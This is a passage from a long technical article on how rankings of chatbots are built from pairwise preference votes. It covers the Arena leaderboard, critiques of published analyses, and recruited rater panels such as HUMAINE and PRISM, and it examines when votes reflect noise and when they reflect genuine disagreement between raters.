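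The consensus can also be wrong. In the researchers' example, a coding expert prefers a terse but correct answer, while two general-purpose raters prefer a polished one with a fatal bug. HJA's consensus ranks the buggy answer first. The expert's ranking is visible in the results, but someone has to notice that it differs and decide whom to believe.

### What HJA finds in simulated and real panels

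In one simulation, six of nine raters were reliable on maths and three on coding, and each guessed almost randomly outside their own field. The models had no labels showing which tasks were maths and which were coding. Option A was much better than option B at coding and somewhat worse at maths, and A's average score across raters was higher than B's. HJA ranked A above B in 48 of 50 runs, a sensitivity-only model did so in 35, and a pooled fit did so in none. The pooled fit failed because A won only 49% of the votes.

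The researchers then used four datasets from Xu and colleagues, in which panels of 10 to 20 language models voted. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted held-out votes.

| Dataset | Pooled Bradley-Terry | Sensitivity only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| Xu and colleagues' own data | 61% | 61% | 62% |

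A model with one ranking and positive sensitivities predicts the same winner for every rater, so it can improve on this measure only by changing the ranking. HJA can predict different winners for different raters, and it beats the sensitivity-only model by six to eight points on the first three datasets. This is good evidence that language models disagree in predictable ways, as well as differing in how noisily they vote. The last dataset has many more options and only about two votes per rater on each pair the rater saw, which makes individual preferences harder to estimate.

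Estimates of a rater's reliability also depend on who else is on the panel. On MT-Bench and UltraFeedback, Llama-4-Scout looked like a nearly random voter. After the researchers removed GLM-4.5-Air, which had unusually high sensitivity and large residuals, Llama-4-Scout appeared moderately sensitive. In Xu and colleagues' data, raters from the same developer tended to have similar preferences. If a panel includes many related models, their shared bias could therefore look like a consensus and make an independent rater look unreliable. Xu and colleagues leave such correlated errors to future work.

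HJA offers limited protection against a large biased group. In a stress test, the researchers added a source that always favored the bottom third of the options and cast about as many votes as the whole panel. On Chatbot Arena, HJA's rankings before and after the source was added had a rank correlation of 0.17, compared with 0.03 for a pooled fit. HJA's correlation was 0.62 on UltraFeedback and −0.33 on Xu and colleagues' data. The researchers conclude that HJA can't certify rankings from adversarial panels.

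### Telling error from dissent

Repeating questions can reveal random voting as well as persistent disagreement. In the noisy coffee office, members of both groups would repeat their earlier choice about 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. By a rough calculation, a hundred repeated comparisons from one rater would usually be enough to distinguish a group member from a coin-tosser.

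It is easy to give a language model the same comparison twice, and its first vote doesn't affect the second unless it is in the prompt. The two answers should swap places the second time, because a model that always picks the first answer shown would otherwise repeat its vote.

A related check looks for cycles in one rater's votes. A rater who votes at random produces a cycle in 25% of sets of three items, while people in both groups of the noisy office do so in about 13%. Qian and colleagues found that their reliability estimates correlated strongly with this kind of consistency. The correlation supports their method on those benchmarks because the check doesn't depend on agreement with other raters.

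Agreement with the final ranking is a poorer guide. Aczel and colleagues note that some unscreened raters agreed with it less than half the time, and describe them as systematically disagreeing with the majority. But the crowdsourced raters made fewer than 40 comparisons each, and someone choosing at random could easily fall below 50% over so few. Other raters may have really preferred a different kind of image.

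A rater who misread the instructions and consistently picks the worse answer would pass both checks. Pairs whose correct answers are known independently of the votes can expose this mistake. For example, running the code would show that the coding expert was right and the other two raters were wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest using expert-labelled pairs to set each rater's starting reliability. They also suggest treating a pair as known if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% agree. This second rule would count a consistent minority of 5% as wrong on every such pair where its tastes differ from the majority's.

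| Rater | Repeats own choices | Pairs with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes at random | About half the time | About half right |
| Misread the instructions | Usually | Mostly wrong |
| Has different tastes | Usually | Mostly right |

Questions with known answers need to test the skill the task requires, since a rater who passes an arithmetic check may still miss a bug in code. Some tasks, such as choosing the better of two poems, have no known answers. On such tasks, a rater who misunderstood the question and one with unusual taste could vote identically, and the analyst would have to ask for their reasons, as researchers did with the essay assessors.

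## Analyses of votes from public chatbot leaderboards

An analyst usually needs several votes from the same person to tell a careless rater from a dissenting one. Public chatbot leaderboards collect millions of votes, but most visitors vote only a few times, and the published records contain little about who they are. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Researchers have looked for disagreement in its votes anyway, mostly by sorting the prompts.

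### How Arena collects and publishes votes

Visitors to Arena read two unnamed chatbots' answers to their prompt, then press one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, or both are bad. The chatbots' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, and visitors can vote as often as they like.

Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site interrupts 10% of single-chatbot sessions to show answers from two random chatbots instead. Prompts in these sessions are longer and harder, and more of them involve coding. Voters in these sessions also favored the answer on the left, and chatbots from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. To correct for these biases, Arena added a term for each to its Bradley-Terry fit,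 but the new votes still changed the mix of prompts behind the scores.

Arena lists a chatbot only after at least 1,000 votes. It publishes each chatbot's rank with a rank spread, the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow. It filters out votes in which an answer revealed the chatbot's identity and, since September 2025, votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns. The changelog describes these users' votes as arbitrary. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes an earlier check that compared each user's votes with the historical distribution. As with the misfit statistics for essay assessors, a test of this kind could remove consistent dissenters along with careless voters.

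In early 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted fewer than three votes per user on average. A public log from August 2024 allows a more detailed count because it gives each voter a scrambled identifier derived from their network address. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found 491,867 identifiers behind about 1.8 million votes, or 3.7 votes each. On chatbots whose versions never changed, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes, and the other 99% averaged about two and a half votes each.

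An address doesn't reliably identify one person, since colleagues who share one would look like a single inconsistent rater, and someone who votes at home and at work would count as two. Still, the log has enough linked votes for some of the methods described earlier. About 24,500 identifiers voted over at least a month and averaged 15 votes each on the unchanged chatbots, as many as each student cast in the Vienna university survey. About 1,300 identifiers judged the same pair of chatbots again more than a month later. An analyst could use these repeats to check whether people tend to prefer the same chatbot again, although Chen and colleagues used them for a different question.

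The log contains no prompts or answers, but it records each prompt's language and whether it involves code, maths or creativity, among other labels. An analyst could therefore follow one identifier's votes across different kinds of prompt. A later public set of about 140,000 votes includes the prompts, but *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not identify the voters, which rules out that kind of analysis.

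Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" buttons work as a "no preference" option. In the August 2024 log, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third of votes favored neither chatbot. Arena uses votes from ordinary chats only if they pick a winner, so that data omits cases where the rater had no preference.

### How the choice of pairs affects the scores

Arena shows some pairs of chatbots more often than others. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, publicly available chatbots usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones may appear more often. Companies can also test unreleased chatbots under code names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised this testing and companies' unequal access to the votes. Arena reweights votes to compensate for how often it shows each pair, and its policy states that the scores "remain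 unbiased" whatever the sampling probabilities.

That claim holds if all raters share one set of Bradley-Terry scores. When raters disagree systematically, there are no shared scores to recover, and the weights only determine which approximation the fit converges to.

The ranking still depends on which chatbots are available. Arena regularly retires older chatbots, so newer ones are never compared with them, and there are no votes on those pairs to reweight. Weighting also makes the scores noisier, because if Arena shows one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts ten times as much.

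The weights also don't correct for who saw a pair. Suppose a new chatbot wins 60% of programmers' votes against its main rival and 45% of everyone else's. If programmers cast half the votes in its launch week, it wins 52.5% overall and leads, but if they cast a fifth in a normal month, it wins 48% and trails. Showing the new chatbot more often during its launch therefore gives launch-week visitors more influence over its score. Arena partly recognises the problem. When a score comes from votes cast before a chatbot's public release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

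### Moondra and colleagues' case against a single ranking

Moondra and colleagues argue that Arena's global ranking hides conflicting groups of voters. Their data cover 52 chatbots and 116 languages, with 89,193 votes that picked a winner and 19,375 ties. They fitted one ranking to all the votes and 388 more to groups defined by language, language family, task type or a combination of these, leaving out groups with fewer than 50 votes.

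Several of their results seem to favor separate rankings.

- For 72% of the decisive votes, another vote on the same pair went the other way and cancelled it out.
- The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about 10% of votes.
- Scores had a far wider spread within languages than in the global ranking, by two orders of magnitude according to the paper's abstract.
- Five of the rankings together "covered" more than 96% of votes, against 21% for the global ranking alone. A vote is covered if at least one ranking gave the actual winner a high enough chance, with a threshold that appears to be 65%.

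Individual chatbots' ranks also varied a lot between languages. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last for Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the apparent noise comes from coherent groups with conflicting preferences, divided mainly by language.

### Cancelled votes and small gaps

The share of votes that cancel out is a poor measure of how divided the voters are. If one chatbot beats another by 64 votes to 36, the 36 losing votes cancel 36 of the winning ones, so 72% of the votes cancel out. This result could come from two fixed camps of 64 and 36 people, or from 100 identical people who each pick the better chatbot 64% of the time, which is the rate expected from a gap of 100 Elo points.

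Moondra and colleagues list global scores for the chatbots. By a rough calculation, identical raters who followed the ranking given by those scores would cancel about three quarters of their votes if every pair came up equally often. The actual figure of 72% therefore gives no reason to think that the raters were divided. The researchers also mention that Arena matches similar chatbots, which would raise the expected share further.

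The global ranking's lack of confident predictions isn't a fault either. If a chatbot's true win rate is 60%, a good ranking should give it a 60% chance of winning, which is below a 70% threshold.

The paper also describes the top 50 chatbots as statistically indistinguishable. On Arena's website in May 2026, the researchers found a gap of only 50 points between first and fiftieth place, which they equate with a 53% chance that the higher-ranked chatbot wins. The standard Elo scale gives 57%. Their conversion table uses powers of *e* instead of 10, although the model defined earlier in their paper uses 10. For a gap of 100 points, the table gives 56%, while *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits ratings in the same way as Arena, gives 64%.

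The table also conflicts with the paper's other results. The best and worst chatbots in the dataset are 277 points apart, which the table's formula converts to a 67% chance that the best beats the worst. Under that formula, no vote could have reached the 70% threshold, yet about 10% did. On the standard scale, the first chatbot in the dataset has an 82% chance of beating the fiftieth, so the top 50 are far from tied.

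### Rankings fitted to fifty votes

The wide spreads within languages are harder to dismiss. They could be a sign that people who share a language agree with each other, but very small groups also produce wide spreads because each chatbot appears in so few votes. Fifty votes involve 100 appearances, fewer than two for each of the 52 chatbots. Many chatbots in such a group will have won or lost all of their comparisons, so maximum likelihood pushes their scores towards plus or minus infinity, and the software stops at some large number.

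The reported size of the effect points to this problem. A spread two orders of magnitude larger than 277 points would be about 27,700 points, which means odds of about 10⁶⁹ to 1, and no group of people prefers one chatbot to another that reliably.

Fifty votes also can't link all 52 chatbots, since that takes at least 51 comparisons. Moondra and colleagues give an example from creative writing in Italian. Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat an Amazon model, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fitted ranking still included all four. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, estimate that a stable ranking for one category needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, at least 60 times the 50-vote minimum that Moondra and colleagues set.

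A ranking fitted to so few votes can also predict those votes almost perfectly, even if every voter tossed a coin. With 1,326 possible pairs, a group of 50 votes will contain about one repeated pair, so votes can rarely contradict each other directly. Moondra and colleagues tested each group's ranking on the same votes used to fit it. Fitting on half of a group's votes and predicting the other half would have been a better test.

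The paper compares the language groups with random groups, which had much narrower spreads. If the random groups were the same size as the language groups, small samples couldn't be the whole explanation, because random groups would be just as prone to extreme scores. But the paper doesn't give the sizes of the random groups. The groups based on task alone also had narrow spreads, but with only ten tasks, they were probably much larger than most language groups. The difference in spread between the language and task groups could therefore come largely from group size.

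### How five rankings can cover almost any votes

Five random rankings of the chatbots can match the 96% coverage figure, so that figure alone does not support the researchers' claim that nearly all users fit into one of five "preference clusters". Each random ranking has a 50% chance of placing a given vote's winner above its loser, so the chance that all five get it wrong is 1 in 32. If the scores within each ranking are so far apart that it predicts every result with near certainty, the five rankings will cover 96.9% of votes on average, whatever the voters prefer.

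Any extreme ranking and its exact reverse together cover every possible vote, because a vote counts as covered if either ranking predicts it. To be useful, a set of rankings would also need a way to choose the right one before seeing the vote.

The algorithm's selections suggest that this is part of what happened. At the 65% threshold, it chose the rankings for Thai, creative prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. These are more likely to be rankings with extreme scores that happened to complement each other than to represent the five main types of chatbot user.

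The researchers also use the 389 rankings to choose sets of chatbots. They estimate that one set of six would satisfy 61% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six in the global ranking. This estimate depends on the same small-group rankings, since nobody voted on most of the chatbots in the set. The simulation of local stability on LMArena data, described earlier, used larger groups but also had to treat types of prompt as types of rater.

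### Differences between languages and differences between people

Some of the variation by language probably arises because chatbots write better in some languages than in others. A chatbot that is fluent in English and clumsy in Arabic should rank lower for Arabic, even if Arabic and English speakers want the same things. People who speak both languages might all rank it highly in English and poorly in Arabic.

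Separate rankings by language would still help users in that case, but would not resolve a conflict between groups of people. Having the same bilingual raters vote in both languages would show how much of the difference comes from the chatbots. Moondra and colleagues treat each vote as coming from a different user and acknowledge that, without voter identities, they can't distinguish disagreement between users from one user's inconsistency. Their data are compatible with disagreement between users but don't establish how much there is.

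### Two votes that change the leader

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines how few votes would have to be removed to change the top chatbot. Testing every possible set of votes would take too long, so the method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two chatbots, removes the most influential votes and refits the model to confirm the change. It may miss smaller sets that would also change the top chatbot.

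| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human raters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, language models as raters | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| Men's professional tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Removing two votes from the Chatbot Arena data moved one version of GPT-4 ahead of another that had been first. Both votes were losses by the version that moved up, to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have the most influence because a vote's effect grows with the difference between the result and the ranking model's prediction. That difference is one half for a loss to an equal opponent and close to 1 for a loss to a much weaker one.

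The result shows that the two versions were almost tied, but not that raters disagreed about them in any lasting way. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games was enough to change the top team, and basketball games have no raters. In the second coffee office, by contrast, 10,000 votes between dark and mild would split about 6,000 to 4,000. Erasing dark's lead would require removing 2,000 votes, or 20%, even though 40% of the people always prefer mild. Collecting more votes would eventually show which of two close chatbots is ahead, unless they are exactly tied, but it would not reduce the disagreement over coffee.

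Small percentages can also be misleading in large datasets. In a contest between two chatbots with *n* votes, a lead of two standard errors is about $2\sqrt n$ votes, which is 480 out of 57,477 (0.8%) or 2,000 out of a million (0.2%). Removing a small, carefully chosen fraction of the votes can therefore erase such a lead, even though it is statistically significant, and the fraction needed shrinks as the number of votes grows. Only the three smallest datasets in the study withstood the removal of 1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench did well because of its expert raters and carefully written questions, but it also had few votes and only six chatbots.

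Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes with random ones, and two of the three chatbots they followed moved by five places in the ranking. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which should shrink the gaps between chatbots without greatly changing their order. The chatbots probably moved because they were close together and each had few votes, since all three together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons.

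In the study's other experiment, four computer science students, chosen for their commitment and given unlimited time, compared essay-like answers to open questions on criteria such as reasoning and writing style. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Careful people evidently disagree about such answers, but the study reports no repeated judgments by the same student, so the disagreement could reflect either lasting differences in taste or uncertainty when two answers were close.

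### Raters who become harder to please

Chen and colleagues used the August 2024 log to study how individual raters change over time. They selected 1.26 million votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions stayed fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among people who kept voting, tracked by identifier, it rose by 1.9 points a month. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher than those who arrived earlier. Most of the rise remained after controlling for language, type of prompt and changes to the site.

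Among votes in 2024 that picked a winner, the higher-rated chatbot's share stayed at about two thirds. So raters can become stricter without affecting the ranking, as long as they do so equally for every chatbot.

This matters for attempts to measure absolute quality. Ordinary pairwise votes identify only the differences between scores. Frick and colleagues use the "both are bad" button to fix their level as well, by adding an imaginary bad chatbot with a score of zero. If the two real chatbots have strengths $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_B$, the chance that the rater rejects both is

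$$P(\text{both bad})=\frac{1}{1+\varphi_A+\varphi_B}.$$

If two chatbots each have a strength of 2, raters would reject both 20% of the time. If raters grow stricter and reject both 30% of the time, the chatbots' estimated strengths would fall to 1.17, even though their answers were as good as before. The zero point depends on raters' expectations, so scores from different years are not comparable unless some unchanged chatbots are rated in each year.

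### Category boards and style adjustment

Arena publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt. In November 2025, it added a board for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and eight for occupational fields such as law, medicine and software. These boards help when chatbots have different strengths, but they group votes by prompt rather than by voter. The legal board includes votes from anyone who asks a legal question, who may be a lawyer, a student or a tenant. If lawyers want precise citations and tenants want plain language, the board averages over their preferences, just as the main ranking does.

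Narrow categories also get too few votes. Frick and colleagues note that questions about SQL, a database language, make up 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Collecting enough SQL votes for a stable ranking would take around a million votes in total.

A second adjustment deals with the way answers look. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, so Arena adds the differences in style to the formula:

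$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(u_i-u_j+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\right)}}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one style feature, such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on the votes. The fit estimates these effects together with the scores. The remaining score, *u*, describes how a chatbot would do against a rival whose answers had the same style. According to *RSI Arena*, this has been the default view since May 2025.

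The adjustment uses one set of effects for all raters. If half of them favor longer answers and the other half favor shorter ones equally strongly, the estimated effect of length is close to zero and adjusting for length does almost nothing, even though length influences everyone's vote. In August 2025, Arena found that the effects of style were different for search-based answers, and returned the search leaderboard to the ordinary formula while it studied the difference.

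Style adjustment also involves a judgment about which reasons for a vote should count. A rater might choose a long answer by mistake, without reading it, or because they really do want more detail. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from the votes alone, and the adjustment removes the effect of both.

### A separate ranking for every prompt

Frick and colleagues went further than categories with Prompt-to-Leaderboard. They trained a language model to read a prompt and produce a Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 chatbots. For a prompt *z*,

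$$P(i\text{ beats }j\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\theta_i(z)-\theta_j(z)\right)}},$$

where $\theta_i(z)$ is chatbot *i*'s score on that prompt. If the scores were the same for every prompt, this would be the ordinary leaderboard. Because the language model recognises similarities between prompts, votes on one database question can inform the ranking for another. This avoids the problem of fitting a separate ranking to a few dozen votes.

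The researchers trained versions of Prompt-to-Leaderboard in several sizes on up to 1.5 million votes and tested them on 41,507 others. The average leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a model that gave every outcome the same probability, and the best version improved on the average leaderboard by several times that margin. Because the test votes were separate from the training votes, this is better evidence than Moondra and colleagues' that a single ranking hides predictable variation.

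They then built a router that sends each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025, Arena visitors compared four versions of it with other chatbots in 8,616 votes, without knowing which was which. All four versions outscored the best single chatbot available to them, a Gemini model with 1364 points. The top version scored 1389, which means it would win about 54% of votes against that Gemini model. The researchers attribute its lead over the other three versions to chance. When the router and Gemini were each scored on their own weakest category, the gap was 51 points, or about 57% of votes. The router sent many maths prompts to OpenAI's o1 and many creative ones to Gemini.

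The method can also rank chatbots over a set of prompts by averaging its predicted win rates. The averages no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so the method fits a new Bradley-Terry ranking to them. With 100 to 250 prompts, this ranking came close to the one that thousands of votes would give for a category such as maths.

Frick and colleagues suggest making personal leaderboards in this way from a user's past prompts. Such a leaderboard would suit the user's tasks, but it would reflect their taste only as far as their prompts reveal it. Prompts show a user's language and perhaps their profession, but the model has no term for the rater, so it can predict only the average vote of people who write similar prompts. Two people with the same prompts would get the same ranking, even if one wanted short answers and the other wanted long ones.

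## Recruited panels whose members' backgrounds are known

A ranking based on the prompt alone can't show whether younger and older people want different things from a chatbot. Several research teams have therefore recruited raters and recorded their age, country, ethnicity or politics along with their votes. An analyst can then rank the chatbots for each group and correct for groups that cast more than their share of the votes.

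### Reweighting votes to match a population

Suppose 60% of younger raters and 40% of older raters prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. On a site where 80% of voters are younger, A wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the votes. In a population where 35% are younger, A would win 47% of the votes. A Bradley-Terry fit would put A 42 Elo points ahead of B on the site and 21 points behind in the population.

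If the site records ages, an analyst can correct the result by weighting each younger rater's vote by 0.35/0.80, or 0.44, and each older rater's by 0.65/0.20, or 3.25. This reduces precision, because 1,000 votes weighted this way are only about as informative as 440 from a sample with the right mix of ages. Real voters can be just as unrepresentative. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which 58% of voters were aged 18 to 34, 7% were 55 or over, and 89% had a college degree.

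Reweighting corrects an unrepresentative mix of raters, provided that older people on the site vote like older people elsewhere. The weighted vote share still doesn't measure average utility, because A could win only 47% of the weighted votes and have the higher average utility if its supporters care more.

The analyst can also average the groups' scores instead of their votes, which sometimes reverses the result. Suppose that in the earlier 70/30 population, the majority that mildly prefers A and the minority that strongly prefers B are known age groups. Averaging their votes puts A narrowly ahead, but averaging their scores puts B ahead, which matches average utility in logits. The match holds only because everyone within each group agrees.

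### HUMAINE's participants and questions

The largest study of this kind is HUMAINE, which Petrova, Gordon and Blindow ran for Prolific and reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). Prolific sells researchers access to survey participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of raters matters. Its *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes its "diverse, representative pool of verified participants" alongside the leaderboard.

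The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and paid them £9 an hour to compare 28 chatbots. They set up 22 strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political groups in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several strata. Within each stratum, an algorithm chose the pairs of chatbots whose outcome was most uncertain.

Participants picked their own topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots for at least three turns. They then said which was better on task performance, communication style, adapting to the conversation, and trust and safety, and which was better overall. They could call a tie on any question.

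The study collected 119,890 answers, about 24,000 per question, and the average participant made barely more than one comparison. The data can show differences between groups, but they provide little evidence on whether people within a group disagree persistently or just vote noisily.

### How the model shares information between groups

HUMAINE uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, which adds ties and group differences to the usual formula. For each question, chatbot *i*'s advantage over chatbot *j* with a given rater is

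$$\eta=(\theta_i-\theta_j)+\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\,(\Delta_i-\Delta_j),\qquad \Delta_i=u_i^{\text{age}}+u_i^{\text{ethnicity}}+u_i^{\text{politics}} .$$

Here θ is a chatbot's baseline score and each *u* is an adjustment for one of the rater's groups. The probabilities of a win and a tie are

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu},$$

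where ν measures how readily people call a tie on that question. For two evenly matched chatbots, a ν of 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time and a ν of 3.7 gives ties 65% of the time.

Because the adjustments add up, a vote from a 60-year-old Labour supporter helps to estimate the effects of both age and politics. The model also uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average. How strongly it pulls depends on τ, the typical size of the differences between groups on one trait, which the fit estimates from all the groups together. Prolific's *HUMAINE* compares τ to a volume control. In a simplified version, a group's raw estimate with standard error *s* becomes

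$$\text{raw estimate}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2} .$$

Suppose a chatbot appears to gain 60 Elo points among older raters, with a standard error of 40. If age groups typically differ by 60 points, the estimate shrinks to 42. If they typically differ by 20 points, it shrinks to 12, because most of the apparent gain is probably noise.

For the main ranking, Petrova and colleagues average the group adjustments, weighting each group by its census share. They therefore average scores across groups, but each group's own score still comes from pooled votes.

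### Age moved the rankings most

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

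Ranks can exaggerate disagreement, because many lower-ranked chatbots had such similar scores that a small change can reorder them. But the strata were similar in size, at 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each, so noise should affect all three traits about equally. The larger shift for age is probably real, although partial pooling widens the contrast by shrinking the differences for the other two traits more. In an earlier release with 27 chatbots, Prolific judged the group differences too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

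Participants called a tie 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner, but 65% of the time when judging trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. A forced choice would have turned nearly two thirds of the safety answers into votes that reflected no clear preference. People aged 55 or over called ties more often overall (12.5%) than those under 35 (9.7%).

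The model assumes that being over 55 changes a chatbot's score by the same amount for Labour and Conservative supporters. To check this, the researchers looked at tie rates for each combination of two traits. Effects specific to a combination accounted for 7% to 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the traits. The largest such effect was 8.5 percentage points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity in the UK. Some of those combinations had very little data. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, contributed 26 observations, and a 10% tie rate in a sample that size has a standard error of about 6 points. Tie rates are also an indirect check, because two groups can call ties equally often and still prefer opposite chatbots.

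Knowing raters' groups also lets an analyst protect the group that a ranking serves worst. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a later release of HUMAINE to find a lottery over chatbots that would do as well as possible in its worst group. On held-out votes, these lotteries raised win rates in the worst-served groups and lowered them modestly in the best-served ones. Small groups limit the method's precision. The smallest ethnic group in their analysis cast 1,392 votes on 15 chatbots, or about 13 per pair, which gives each pair's win rate a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

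### PRISM and its returning participants

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had earlier recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, also through Prolific, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Most participants held six conversations in English: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 chatbots answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider. The highest-rated chatbot then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the participant to rate.

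The researchers converted the ratings into pairwise results and found that rankings varied by region and subject. One Mistral model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and a Llama model fell seven places in Asia. But random samples of 100 people could barely separate the top ten chatbots, so some of the regional shifts may be noise.

In the US sample, no chatbot had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite among the four answers. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single chatbot shouldn't be expected to satisfy everyone. They may be right, but this figure doesn't establish it, because identical raters who preferred the best chatbot to each of three equally good rivals 71% of the time would also pick it from the four 45% of the time.

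They also simulated letting a panel choose one chatbot for everyone. Compared with representative panels of the same size, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose chatbots that were better for the US sample on average but worse for its non-white members.

PRISM's ratings contain noise as well as disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies 44 cases in which a participant rated the same answer to the same prompt twice and gave ratings 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The search kept only gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

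*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 participants two years later, mainly to try chatbots trained on the earlier ratings. Participants were shown what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. This is evidence that their principles were stable, but their votes could still have changed. Participants also rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, and their top-rated chatbot matched their top-ranked one only 69% of the time.

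The researchers then gave GPT-4o each participant's background and self-described values, and asked it to rank the same conversations. It picked the participant's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The profile seems to have helped predict the participant's choice, but much less than the participant's own ratings did. A model that simulates participants better might narrow that gap.

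### Community Alignment and the choice of answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a larger dataset collected at Meta. Raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India repeatedly chose the best of four answers. Two thirds of their choices were in languages other than English.

| | HUMAINE | PRISM | Community Alignment |
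|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23,404 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | US and UK | 75 countries of birth | Five |
| Comparisons per person | About 1 on average | Median 19 | Median 67 |
| Prompts shared by at least 10 raters | None by design | None by design | 2,582 |

The shared prompts let an analyst compare people who saw exactly the same answers. With dozens of choices from each rater, the analyst can also look for latent classes within a country or age group. Choosing the best of four answers provides more information about differences in taste than a pairwise vote, as the earlier results on three-way choices suggest.

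In a separate survey, 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the same countries chose between answers that reflected different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within every country. Most people's average choice was near the middle, but many leaned clearly in each direction.

Some of this spread must be noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, and roughly seven of them would have concerned any one contrast in values. If everyone chose at random between the traditional, balanced and secular answers, individual averages would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking whether people leaned the same way in both halves of their answers would help separate lasting differences from chance.

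In the study, the answers of 21 chatbots mostly leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When one chatbot wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking it for four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%. If a grieving user sees only secular advice, no number of votes will reveal that the user would have preferred a religious answer. Community Alignment therefore used deliberately varied answers, which makes disagreement easier to find but doesn't show how often it arises with ordinary chatbot answers.

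### Professions and prompts

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, runs its leaderboard among its own contributors, who get free access to many chatbots. Voting is "voluntary and unpaid", according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (January 2026), Gu, Jeong and colleagues reported on 108,176 prompts that led to comparisons, using contributors' résumés to identify their professions.

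Adding profession to the Bradley-Terry fit improved it significantly. The test statistic was 393, when chance alone would give about 209. Controlling for the topic of the prompt lowered it to 305, which removed about half of the excess. Differences in what people ask may therefore explain much of the apparent difference in taste. On coding prompts, software engineers gave Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher scores than other voters did, but the engineers' coding prompts were more often about managing servers, while other people's were more often about spreadsheets.

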